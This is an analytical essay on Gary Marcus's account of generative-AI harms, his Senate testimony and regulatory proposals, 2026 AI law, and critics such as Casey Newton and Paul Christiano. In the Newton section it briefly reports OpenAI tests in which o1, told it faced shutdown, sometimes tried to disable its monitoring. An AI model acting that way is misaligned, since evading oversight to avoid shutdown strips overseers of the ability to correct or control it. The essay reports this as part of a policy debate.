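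The table also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong film title matters much less than a wrong dose of medicine. According to the book-summary service Shortform, Marcus and Davis had pointed out in *Rebooting AI* that AI had mostly done jobs where failure does little harm, such as recommending books. They feared that people would give the same kind of system jobs where failure could kill people, and that it would then make idiotic mistakes that no human would make.

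### Why a swindler can live with errors

Fraud, by contrast, can be profitable even when nearly every attempt fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fraudster spends $1,000 on a million chatbot-written messages, and that one message in 20,000 tricks someone out of $400. The scheme fails 99.995% of the time and takes in $20,000. A lawyer could not use a tool that failed so often, but each failed message costs the fraudster only a tenth of a cent. Chatbots help the fraudster by making each attempt cheap and reasonably fluent.

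In his interview with Hendrix, Marcus tied misuse more closely to weakness, saying that because the systems are so bad at factuality, people use them for misinformation, phishing and other cybercrime. He added that other forms of AI might be able to constrain themselves. Unreliability explains accidents well but misuse only in part. A system that could tell true from false might refuse to write a false news story, but only if its makers also decided that it should, and someone who removed the refusal would have a system better at deceiving people than an unreliable one.

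Marcus also worries that widespread fakes will erode trust. In *This is the teenage phase of AI*, an interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, he described "tools with extraordinary power that are completely unreliable" and predicted a world in which no one trusts anything. Democracies would struggle to function in such a world. People could lose trust without believing any particular fake, because knowing that anyone can make one gives them a reason to doubt genuine recordings too.

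### The four problems of *Taming Silicon Valley*

The 2023 essay did not explain why companies would keep releasing products with these faults. Marcus answers this in *Taming Silicon Valley*, where three of the four problems he describes concern the industry.

The technical problem with generative AI is that it is, in a phrase Marcus borrows from the military, "frequently wrong, and never in doubt". People who are unsure usually sound unsure, but a chatbot can state a hallucination as confidently as a fact, so users can't tell from its tone which answers to check.

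The next problem is irresponsible companies. OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would work for humanity, free from the need to make money. Nine years later, Marcus writes, Microsoft was due to receive about half of OpenAI's first $92 billion in profits. He adds that many executives say they fear losing control of AI but still race to build it, with no serious proposal for controlling it.

Marcus also objects to hype because it misleads investors and because he thinks companies use the promise of future benefits to ask for favours now. In late 2023, for example, OpenAI told the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. Marcus replies that the company could pay for licences. Hype probably makes accidents more likely too, since people who have heard that a machine is nearly superhuman have less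 reason to check its answers.

The last of the four is the concentration of power in a few firms. Meta's leadership decided internally that the benefits of letting anyone download its Llama 2 model outweighed the risks. Marcus argues that if they were wrong, everyone will suffer, although nobody outside the company had a say. He also worries about subtler influence, citing an experiment by the Cornell researchers Maurice Jakesch and Mor Naaman, which found that writing with an opinionated language model can shift people's own views, often without their noticing. A company could therefore influence millions of users through its choice of training data, without openly arguing for any view.

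Marcus told the Senate in May 2023 that a "perfect storm" was forming as irresponsible companies widely deployed an inherently unreliable technology, with too little regulation to restrain them. Unreliability and deployment are two of the factors multiplied above, and corporate conduct and regulation affect whether anyone limits them.

Marcus thinks the companies have little reason to prevent these harms on their own. He told Hendrix that they resemble the factories that once dumped chemicals into the water and left society to clean up. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a stranger, the stranger is harmed, but the subscriber may be satisfied and the company keeps their business. The argument is weaker when the customer is the victim, because customers who get bad answers can leave. Competition should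 therefore reduce ordinary mistakes faster than it reduces defamation or deepfakes.

### The twelve threats

The book's third chapter is titled "The Twelve Biggest Threats of Generative AI", according to the library catalogue EconBiz. Berkowitz lists all twelve in his review, and they fall into four types.

#### Deliberate deception

Two of the threats are disinformation and market manipulation. To show senators how easy it had become to produce disinformation, Marcus had a friend ask ChatGPT for a story about space aliens conspiring with Congress to keep humanity on a single planet. In a few minutes, it produced a story headlined "Our Future Stolen: Elites and Aliens Conspire Against Humanity", which described a leak of classified documents by an anonymous user called "Patriot2023". The story included made-up officials at the FBI and the Department of Energy, and an invented quotation in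 which Elon Musk blamed "extraterrestrial sabotage" for faults at SpaceX.

The friend wanted false sources and fake quotations, and ChatGPT produced them in the tone of a real news report, so hallucination, a serious fault in a research assistant, was useful here. The story dated Musk's complaint to 1 June 2023, two weeks after the hearing where Marcus wanted to use it. This error would ruin a news article, but a propagandist could correct it in seconds. The demonstration shows that such stories are easy to produce, but not how many people would read or believe them, and Marcus himself calls the example tongue-in-cheek.

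#### Mistakes in ordinary use

This type consists of accidental misinformation, defamation, bias and over-reliance on unreliable systems. As an example of defamation, Marcus cites a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor in Washington, DC, of sexual harassment, though nobody had set out to smear the professor.

Bias is harder to spot because the output doesn't look like an error. Marcus told Hendrix that software for screening job applicants would probably not recommend a ballet dancer for a programming job, because few past programmers had been dancers. The system would be correctly reproducing a pattern in its training data but would still be unfair to the applicant, who might never hear back and would have no way to find out why.

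#### Crime and abuse

The dangers Marcus lists include sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent, crime in general, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Criminals have used AI to copy a relative's voice, fake a kidnapping and demand a ransom. The copy can be far from perfect because it only has to fool one frightened person for a few minutes over the phone.

The evidence is stronger for some of these threats than for others. The voice scams had already happened, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyberattacks. For biological weapons, Marcus cites only Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who speculated that people could make them using freely available models, which lack the safeguards of commercial ones.

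#### Costs that fall on everyone else

The remaining threats are the loss of privacy, the use of creative work without permission, and damage to the environment. Marcus and a colleague asked image generators for an Italian plumber and got Mario, the Nintendo character. Since the models keep no record of their sources, users get no warning when a picture closely follows someone's work. Most people would recognize Mario, but a user might not recognize a copy of a little-known photographer's work, publish it in good faith, and be sued.

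Berkowitz points out that extinction is not among the twelve threats. *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) quotes Marcus as "not personally that concerned" about it "at least for now". Unemployment isn't on the list either, although he warns in the introduction that employers could use recordings of their workers' keystrokes to train the software that replaces them. The harm comes mainly from the system's mistakes in only four or five of the twelve. None of them requires AGI, so the title of the 2023 essay fits the whole list better than the phrase "mediocre AI" does.

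### From unmet hopes to a "grim" default

At the end of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis wrote that their biggest fear was that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", rather than that machines would wipe people out or turn them into paper clips. They were afraid that AI's potential for good would go unrealized. According to Shortform's summary of the book, a machine that really understood what it read could take in all the research in a field, which no human expert can do, and help solve problems in medicine, economics and the environment.

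In interviews too, Marcus used to spend much of his time reassuring people about AI. Behavioral Scientist published one under the title *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*. In a video for the website Big Think, Marcus said that people who were scared of AI were "scared about the wrong things". He meant above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that runs out of metal for making paper clips and starts to use people instead.

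By 2024 Marcus wrote that the default, meaning what will happen if nobody acts, "is grim". He had once eagerly bought the latest gadgets, but now he wrote of technology, "I dread it". In 2019 he and Davis had worried about machines that people might one day trust with a car or a hospital ward, whereas he now described a "vast, uncontrolled experiment on our whole population" that was already running.

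Marcus attributes the change to ChatGPT's popularity, not to better AI. The technology behind it "wasn't really new", he told Hendrix, and people in the field already knew how to build such things, but he had not expected it to be so popular. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months, and he says companies that had treated chatbots as research began to see them as a source of money. Google had kept a chatbot called LaMDA in-house for years because it was not reliable enough.

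Marcus illustrates the companies' change of attitude with Microsoft's decision in February 2023 to keep Sydney running after its conversation with the *New York Times* journalist. He had expected the company to withdraw it, at least for a time, as it had withdrawn Tay. It later came out that Microsoft had received warnings that something like this could happen. A few weeks after the incident, the company laid off a team that worked on responsible AI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Marcus thinks Microsoft did, and that Google gave up its earlier caution to compete.

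The comparison between Tay and Sydney is not quite fair. Pranksters had pushed Tay into repeating Nazi slogans in public, whereas Sydney's outburst came in a private conversation with one journalist, so Microsoft had less reason to shut Sydney down at once. Google's change of policy is better evidence for Marcus, because the company had judged its chatbot too unreliable to release and then released one within months of ChatGPT's success.

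In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus still holds the hopes of *Rebooting AI*. He writes that the potential upside of AI is as enormous as Silicon Valley wants people to believe, and he repeats that trustworthy AI will be transformational when it arrives. In 2019 he blamed the delay mostly on a mistaken research strategy, and by 2024 he also blamed greed.

### The balance in October 2026

In March 2023, Marcus took part in a public debate on whether ChatGPT would do more harm than good. He returned to the question on 24 October 2026 in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). He concluded that "it's not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has been a net detriment to society.

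Many of the harms Marcus lists come from "Taming Silicon Valley" (2024): sexual deepfakes, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, and the taking of artists' and writers' work. He adds "cognitive surrender", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking, and governments' subtle influence on LLMs' answers. He concedes that the effects on jobs have so far been smaller than some people expected.

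The newest item was a wave of computer break-ins that some people were calling "Black October". Jason Clinton of Anthropic had warned that things would get much worse before they got better, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had responded "Code red". Marcus agreed with both, but noted that Clinton expected the bad period to last perhaps only a year or two. If Clinton is right, Marcus was weighing AI's benefits against its harms at one of the worst moments.

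Marcus cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, who had sometimes been fairly positive about AI but had just argued that many of the expected benefits were not appearing. Marcus acknowledges that some of his friends have got a lot out of generative AI, mainly for writing code, which was also the biggest gain he had named in *Taming Silicon Valley*. He adds that the technology could still "pull down the entire economy".

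Marcus lists harms and benefits without estimating their size, so a reader who thinks the gains in programming are very large, or the break-ins temporary, could accept every item and reach the opposite conclusion. He also leaves out medicine and science, the fields where he had placed his greatest hopes for AI in the 2024 book.

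## The regulation Marcus asks for

Marcus's plan for regulation follows from his account of accidents, in which harm grows with the number of people who use an unreliable product and its makers can't soon make it reliable. He therefore wants the government to limit how many people a product reaches before somebody outside the company has checked it. He proposed this to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, testifying beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In *Taming Silicon Valley* he added rules about data, money and international cooperation, and appealed to citizens because he doubted that Congress would act without pressure.

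### The Senate hearing

According to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official U.S. Senate transcript, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus began with a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of new medicines. If a company wants to give something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Finally, he asked for public funding for safety research, including work on systems that can reason about what they are doing, because he thought existing ones were poor at behaving honestly.

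Marcus told Senator Dick Durbin that the agency should probably have Cabinet rank, because there were many risks and keeping track of them was a full-time job. He also proposed an international body modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but devoted to AI safety.

Altman agreed with much of this. Both men told Senator Lindsey Graham that the United States needed an agency, and Altman said it should license AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. But they disagreed about what should trigger scrutiny. Altman proposed a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on what a model could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. He said the licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. Marcus wanted scrutiny to depend on the size of the audience. He had signed the letter calling for a pause in training, but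 he told Senator Josh Hawley that he mainly wanted to hold back deployment until companies had good safety cases. He said a company might release a product to a million or even 10 million people, but not to 100 million without outside review.

A threshold based on the number of users works for mistakes, which multiply with use, but works badly for misuse, since one person with an obscure model might do the damage. A threshold based on ability would cover that model, but a weak, error-prone chatbot could reach everyone without triggering it. A law could use both, and neither man said anything that rules this out.

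### What the maker of a medical chatbot would have to show

Marcus told the senators that medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots needed "really tight regulation". In *Taming Silicon Valley*, he cites medical chatbots that gave accurate information less than half the time, though that figure describes the systems of 2024 or earlier. His most specific account of a review is in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), the written answers he sent the Senate a month after the hearing, where he compares the process to clinical trials. A new drug's maker has to present evidence that the drug is safe and works, usually after testing it on progressively larger groups of people. The FDA does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

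Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. Under Marcus's rules, it would go through roughly these stages:

1. **Small trial.** The company registers the chatbot and tries it with, say, 2,000 volunteers. Marcus wants only minimal requirements for research on this scale.
2. **Safety case.** Before a large release, the company submits a written argument, with evidence, that the benefits outweigh the harms. For this product the evidence would have to include how often the chatbot misses an emergency or overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, and whether patients would do better or worse with a web search.
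3. **Outside review.** Independent experts examine the case and can ask for more data or further safeguards. One obvious safeguard is to refer suicidal users to a person who can help. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that had failed to do this and seemed to have played a part in a user's death.
4. **Release and audit.** The chatbot gets a licence, and its output carries a watermark, a hidden signal that lets investigators trace text to its source. Auditors keep checking for medical misinformation, and the agency can order a recall.

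The reviewers would also need to know what the company had trained the chatbot on. Marcus pointed out at the hearing that a test is less informative the more of its material was in the model's training data. A chatbot may do very well on published medical exams because it was trained on them.

Marcus wants checks after release as well as before, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose reviewers read n = 3,000 trial conversations and find no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000, so the trial can't confidently rule out any lower rate. At 1 in 1,000, a hundred million conversations would contain about 100,000 dangerous answers. A release limited to a million conversations would contain about 1,000, which should be enough for auditors to notice the problem while it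 is still small.

The calculation assumes that the volunteers ask the same sorts of questions as later users. If they don't, on Marcus's own view of neural networks even a trial that turned up no problems could make the system look safer than it is.

### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

A drug company tells the FDA which disease its pill treats, so reviewers know what to measure. A general chatbot also writes wedding speeches and computer code, and no trial can cover everything people will ask of it. A company could even avoid a specifically medical review by calling its chatbot a general assistant, and patients would still ask it about their symptoms.

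At the hearing, Montgomery proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She did not want a new agency. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker can't classify it under one use. Marcus's written answers suggest a compromise. He imagined an agency organized like the FDA, with directors for kinds of AI and for particular dangers, such as cybercrime, market manipulation and state-sponsored disinformation. Reviewers would test a general model for a list of dangers without trying to test every possible use. Auditors would later have to find any dangers missing from the list.

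Updates are a harder problem because companies often change their chatbots, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. If every change needs a review, the agency will delay repairs as well as changes that introduce new faults. If no change needs one, a company can win approval for one model and sell another. Neither Marcus's testimony nor his written answers settle which changes should need a review.

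Recall works for a chatbot that runs on its maker's own computers, because the maker can switch it off, but it does little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Marcus's example for the Senate raises a similar difficulty. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and write code, and he wanted an agency to demand assurances about cybersecurity before such a product came out. But an independent developer had built Auto-GPT as open-source software a few weeks after OpenAI released the tools for it. Under Marcus's rule that small releases should be regulated lightly, it might have needed only to register.

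Review also delays access to useful chatbots. PrometheusRoot, a website that reviews books on AI, complains that Marcus leaves out people who get useful help from chatbots and could not otherwise consult an expert. The safety case he asks for does weigh benefits against harms, but those harms don't include a patient going without a good chatbot during the review. How much this matters depends on how good the chatbot is, which nobody can be sure of before testing it.

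### The demands in *Taming Silicon Valley*

In the book, Marcus's demands extend beyond the release of AI systems to what goes into them, who pays when they do harm, and what kind of AI the government should encourage.

#### Data and privacy

Marcus wants companies to get permission before they train on copyrighted work and to pay for a licence. The duty begins with training, so an illustrator wouldn't have to show that a particular picture copied hers. In his written answers he added that government inspectors should be able to ask whether a given work is in a training set, and that the company should pay for the check. In the book he compares the payments to music royalties, which are small sums paid each time others use the work. The rule is meant to stop companies from taking creative work without consent, as in the case of the Mario picture.

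One of his written proposals went much further. After about three years, systems that could not identify and pay the sources of their output would have lost legal access to copyrighted material. If Congress had adopted this in June 2023, the deadline would have passed in mid-2026. Chatbots can now cite web pages they look up, but they still can't reliably trace an answer to the training documents that shaped it. The proposal would therefore have stopped companies from training today's kind of LLM on copyrighted work, even if they were willing to pay.

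Jewell argues that stricter rules on intellectual property would mostly serve people who are already powerful, and that a public used to pirated software will not support such rules. Marcus wants to help working artists and writers. But publishers and record companies own many of the rights, and the richest AI companies could most easily afford the licences, so a permission rule could strengthen both unless lawmakers also helped small creators and small developers make deals.

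Marcus wants companies to have a duty to keep personal information private from the moment they collect it. The book's examples include cars that record their owners' routes and messages, and a chatbot that showed some users' private conversations to others. Altman told the Senate that people should be able to opt out of having their data used for training. Marcus wants companies to get permission first, at least for copyrighted work. The difference is large in practice because most people never change a default setting. When the two men testified, several senators pointed out that the United States had no national privacy law.

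#### Transparency and liability

Marcus says the public should demand five kinds of transparency: about data, algorithms, sources, environmental and labour impact, and corporate conduct. At the hearing he said that the public need not see everything, but that some enforcement body must be able to inspect the models and their data and run tests. Without such access, nobody outside a company can check its claims about accuracy or discover whether its choice of data pushes users towards certain opinions.

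Liability applies after harm has happened. Marcus wants companies to be liable for the harm their systems cause directly and for some indirect harm, such as the mass production of disinformation with their tools. He worries about two legal gaps. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from being sued over what their users post. Marcus argued at the hearing that producing new content differs from reproducing someone else's, but he said nobody knew for certain how the law applied to chatbots. He also told Hendrix that defamation law usually considers intent, which a machine doesn't have.

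Hawley suggested a simpler plan, which was to let anyone harmed by AI sue the company. Marcus accepted lawsuits as one remedy but said they could take a decade or more. Victims also need to know who harmed them before they can sue, and a job applicant rejected by software may not. This is one reason he wants licences and watermarks, which would let investigators trace an output to the system that made it. Watermarks help least with deliberate abuse, since a fraudster can choose a system that doesn't add them.

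#### AI literacy

AI literacy means teaching people what these systems can and can't do, so that they know when to check an answer. Altman told the senators that users were "pretty sophisticated" about verifying what ChatGPT told them, although he worried that they would use their own judgement less as the models improved. Michael Rosen similarly writes in his Washington Free Beacon review that users have learned not to take chatbots at face value. Better education could make them even more careful, but it doesn't protect people who never used the system, such as the law professor whom a chatbot defamed.

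#### Oversight and the agency

Marcus asks for oversight by independent scientists and for "multiple layers" of oversight. The layers in his Senate proposals are review by outside experts before release, audits afterwards, an agency with the power of recall, and courts. He told Hendrix that the agency was the most important piece, because Congress can't write a new law for each new model. He said senators shouldn't judge chatbots one at a time, just as nobody would want them poring over the trial data for Wegovy, the weight-loss drug. He praised the Federal Trade Commission for using its existing powers against fraud, but he called the American system of scattered agencies "muddling through".

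Marcus disputes the claim that regulation kills innovation, using examples from Mark MacCarthy's book *Regulating Digital Industries*. Radio took off after the government decided who could broadcast on which frequencies, and aviation grew once there were rules for sharing the air. Radio is a weak parallel because chatbots don't drown each other out as broadcasters on the same frequency do. Aviation is closer, because people had to trust aircraft before they would buy tickets.

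There are several reasons to distrust a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually get captured by the industries they regulate, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that companies could "run circles around" an agency without scientific expertise. Evan Selinger, reviewing the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, pointed out that the FDA is itself precarious. PrometheusRoot reports that Marcus admits his model is imperfect and underfunded, and finds him vague about what the agency would do from day to day.

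Marcus himself warned the senators about capture, saying that rules could become a kind of "greenwashing" that changes nothing and burdens small firms so heavily that only the big ones survive. In the book he calls capture and inertia, meaning passing no law at all, the "twin enemies". His main safeguard against capture is to bring in scientists who don't work for the companies. They would help, but an agency also has to compete with those companies for staff, and nobody at the hearing explained how it would pay its staff.

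Rosen thinks the large AI companies want regulation because it would lock out smaller rivals, and he would rather have industry associations write enforceable standards. Marcus replies that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. He addresses the cost to small firms in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), an excerpt from the book. There he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open by the thousand. But a hygiene inspection costs far less than a clinical trial, so the comparison is a better argument for light rules than for the kind of review Marcus wants. His distinction between small and large releases is a stronger reply. A start-up with 10,000 users would only have to register, and by the time it had 100 million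 it could probably afford the review.

#### Tax incentives, research and an international body

Marcus also wants the government to change what companies find profitable. He told Hendrix that tax incentives for "pro-social" AI might move them in a better direction. Congress would have to define the term, and companies would argue that their own products qualified. The book also endorses a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in case AI destroys many jobs.

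Marcus also wants the government to pay for research on more trustworthy kinds of AI, as it once did for medicine and aviation. He argues that nearly all private money has gone into making neural networks bigger, and that rival approaches can't compete for staff or computers. This proposal depends on his technical views more than his others do. A reader who expects LLMs to become reliable could still support his proposals on liability, privacy and outside review, but would see less reason to pay for an alternative.

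Marcus wants an international body because even a strong American agency would have no power over a harmful product from abroad, and because a company might otherwise have to train a separate model for each of 190 countries, which would take a lot of money and energy. He thought the prospect of training so many models would give companies a reason to support global rules. When Durbin asked how such a body could get authority over everyone, Marcus answered that this was probably above his pay grade. Senator Chris Coons suggested starting with something like the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a shared account of the science without regulating anyone. The UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but such a panel can't inspect a company or recall a product.

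### Why Marcus writes about persuasion, and asks for a boycott

At the hearing Marcus told the senators that anyone sitting next to Altman could see he was sincere about his fears. He is much more critical in the book, noting that Altman testified he had no equity in OpenAI but didn't mention an indirect stake. Altman owned stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, which owned stock in OpenAI. By then Marcus saw companies' influence over the public and politicians as the main obstacle to regulation, and he devotes several chapters to it.

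In the excerpt, Marcus describes how he thinks the industry protects itself from regulation. He says promises of enormous profits make governments afraid to interfere, and warnings that China will get there first make delay look dangerous. Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and makes the products sound more powerful than they are. He writes that dozens of technology leaders signed a statement about that risk in May 2023, and that none of them appears to have slowed down. This doesn't prove that their fear was insincere, because leaders who feared extinction might still have thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

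Companies also ask governments to wait for proof of harm. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said in May 2023 that no one should regulate AI until it had done at least a little harm, and suggested a thousand dollars' worth as a measure. Marcus compares such arguments to the tobacco industry's complaints that nobody had done the right studies. The comparison is harsh on Schwarz, since in early 2023 there was far less evidence of harm from chatbots than there had been from cigarettes. Marcus's better point is that if nobody can trace who produced a piece of disinformation, victims can't prove where the harm came from, so a government that waits for proof may never act.

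Marcus therefore asks readers to press their representatives to treat technology policy as seriously as immigration or the economy, and to boycott generative AI companies that don't pay the people whose work they use. As an example of what protest can do, the book describes a city development that a large technology company abandoned after a long local campaign. Kirkus Reviews found his case for public pressure convincing.

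He told Hendrix that he did not use generative AI himself and that a six-month boycott would have an amazing effect, because the companies depend heavily on investors' expectations. If aeroplanes kept crashing, he said, people would tell the airlines to come back when the planes worked. But people who refuse to fly are protecting their own lives, whereas much of the harm on Marcus's list falls on artists, voters and victims of fraud. Someone who boycotts chatbots gives up a handy tool and gets little protection in return. Marcus recognizes this and makes the boycott a moral question, like refusing to buy goods made by underpaid workers.

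Jewell sees little sign that the public cares, and notes that AI's dangers hardly came up in the 2024 presidential campaign. Marcus told Hendrix that he hadn't written the book assuming he would succeed, and that he didn't expect Congress to create the agency any time soon. The boycott has probably become harder to organize since 2024, when Marcus asked how many people really needed a chatbot. By October 2026 he had conceded that some of his friends got a lot out of generative AI.

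### The law at the end of 2026

In 2024, Marcus complained in *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse* that "not one law has passed" in Washington to deal with the risks in his book. Congress acted on one of those risks in May 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The European Union has gone much further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and which Marcus supports. The table compares his main proposals with the European law and with American practice.

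| | Marcus's proposal | EU AI Act | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Number of users | Risky uses; for general models, mainly the computing power used in training | The most capable models |
| Before release | Safety case and outside review | Assessment, sometimes by an outside body, for risky uses; developers' own tests for the largest general models | Voluntary early access for the government |
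| After release | Audits and recall | Reports of serious incidents; the European Commission can order a recall | Export controls, which forced one withdrawal |
| Training data | Permission and payment | Public summary; copyright owners can opt out | No general federal rule |

A company that sold the medical chatbot as a medical device in Europe would generally need an outside body to assess it first, but a general-purpose chatbot that also answers medical questions would not need that assessment. The general-purpose chatbot's developer has to test for serious risks only if regulators place the model in the top category. They presume a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but they can also consider how many users it has, which is closer to Marcus's test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for risky uses, in some cases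 until August 2028.

The American government has acquired some of the powers Marcus asked for, though hardly in the form he had in mind. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

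Under Marcus's plan, a company would have to prove its case to outside scientists. The American framework lets officials look at the model but doesn't put the same burden of proof on the company. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published standards, a company can't know what would get its product withdrawn, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating rivals equally. The withdrawal did show that a government can take a leading AI model off the market within days if the model runs on the company's own computers.

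In the autumn of 2026, when he gave the PBS News and Fox Business interviews, Marcus still thought self-regulation was not enough. That December in Dubai, he called for global rules that followed the same FDA model he had proposed to the Senate three and a half years earlier.

On the day of the PBS interview, President Trump said that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Blumenthal had raised the same worry in 2023, warning that the rest of the world would not pause if America did. Marcus replied that research must continue to keep pace with foreign rivals, and that he wanted to restrict only massive-scale releases. That would let American laboratories go on building better models while reviewers checked the ones already built. But companies pay for research partly with what their products earn, so a long review of a popular product would slow research too.

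## Critics who accept one half of his view and reject the other

Marcus considers AI weak but wants strict rules for it, and many of his critics accept only one of these views. The journalist Casey Newton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano are at least as alarmed as he is, but by how much AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, think AI's limits or its slow spread through society give people time to adapt, so governments don't need the advance controls Marcus asks for.

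### Newton on the comforts of scepticism

Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, went to a conference on AI in Berkeley in late 2024 and noticed that people who build or study the systems criticize them very differently from people who write about them from outside. That December, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he divided critics into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and sucks". He put himself in the first group and associated the second with Marcus, though he granted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

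As evidence that AI is real, Newton first cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He also kept a file of surprising uses, which grew by an item or two most weeks. One bank credited AI with halving its customers' losses to scams, and other systems had detected tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

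Newton thinks that a technology good enough to do these things is also good enough to do serious damage. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who said the number of attempted attacks the company saw each day had risen from about 100 million to 750 million in six or seven months. Those figures cover attempts, not break-ins, and don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Newton also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers led o1 to believe that it would be shut down and that its actions were monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. He added that OpenAI had left the model free to be devious, so the result was no reason to panic.

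Newton accuses sceptics of "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its builders raise the ceiling. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's everyday reasoning, but GPT-4 got all of his old test questions right. The blogger Scott Alexander had described this as a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, somebody (usually Marcus) finds a trivial task that it fails and says the task needs real intelligence, a bigger model does the task, and the critics move on to a slightly harder one. Someone who follows only the failures may expect the whole industry to collapse, as Marcus more or less predicted when he wrote that generative AI would "soon flame out". Newton worries that such a person has no plan if it doesn't.

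Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed that society should prepare at once for more dangerous AI. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, "but I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong would justify immediate action, because a global treaty might take a decade to negotiate. He also denied ever expecting AI to go away. He expected AGI to come, "just not soon", and LLMs to remain as one tool among many.

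Marcus's main objection was that Newton had set up a false choice. A system that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda and deepfakes, and armed forces might pick targets with one that hallucinates. Marcus also thought Newton had confused generative AI with AI in general in his list of achievements. He suspected that some of them came from specialized programs, which offer little evidence about whether scaling LLMs leads to AGI. He replied to the point about his old test questions that companies had probably trained the newer models on his published examples, while the general weakness remained.

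Marcus and Newton were partly measuring different things. Marcus deliberately looks at AI's worst performance, because someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice needs to know how badly it can do. Newton looks at its best performance, because an attacker can run a system repeatedly and needs only its best attempt. Newton is therefore right that a list of errors is a poor guide to what a determined criminal can do with AI, but Marcus is also right that its successes reveal little about what happens to a careless patient.

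Benjamin Riley, an education writer and a friend of Marcus's, objected to Newton's account of the other sceptics. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted sceptics into eight groups, among them cognitive scientists, linguists, teachers and artists, and asked whether the members of each group think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups. His answer was "kind of" for the group he calls neo-Luddites, commentators such as the journalist Ed Zitron who expect AI to be discarded. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics besides Marcus, Newton named only people from this group.

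Riley shows that Newton misdescribed what most sceptics believe, but Newton also claimed that Marcus's arguments give "academic credentials and a sheen of empirical rigor" to people who want to dismiss AI. Marcus compared this to blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers like her music. The comparison fails in one respect, since a phrase like "soon flame out" is about AI's prospects and a casual reader could easily take it as a reason to stop worrying. But Newton offered no evidence that Marcus's readers are less prepared than anyone else.

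A few days later, Marcus wrote in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that he had never denied that models were still improving, only that they were improving as fast as they had between 2019 and 2022. He called Newton's concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, legitimate, but argued that nobody can plan a defence against it without judging realistically how far AI has come and how long is left. This is a sensible standard, and it makes his advice only as good as his estimate of the time left. Models have improved much faster since 2024 than his reply suggested they would.

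### Christiano's warning and the problem of graders

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. While there he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training on people's ratings. He later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement on joining, in which he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

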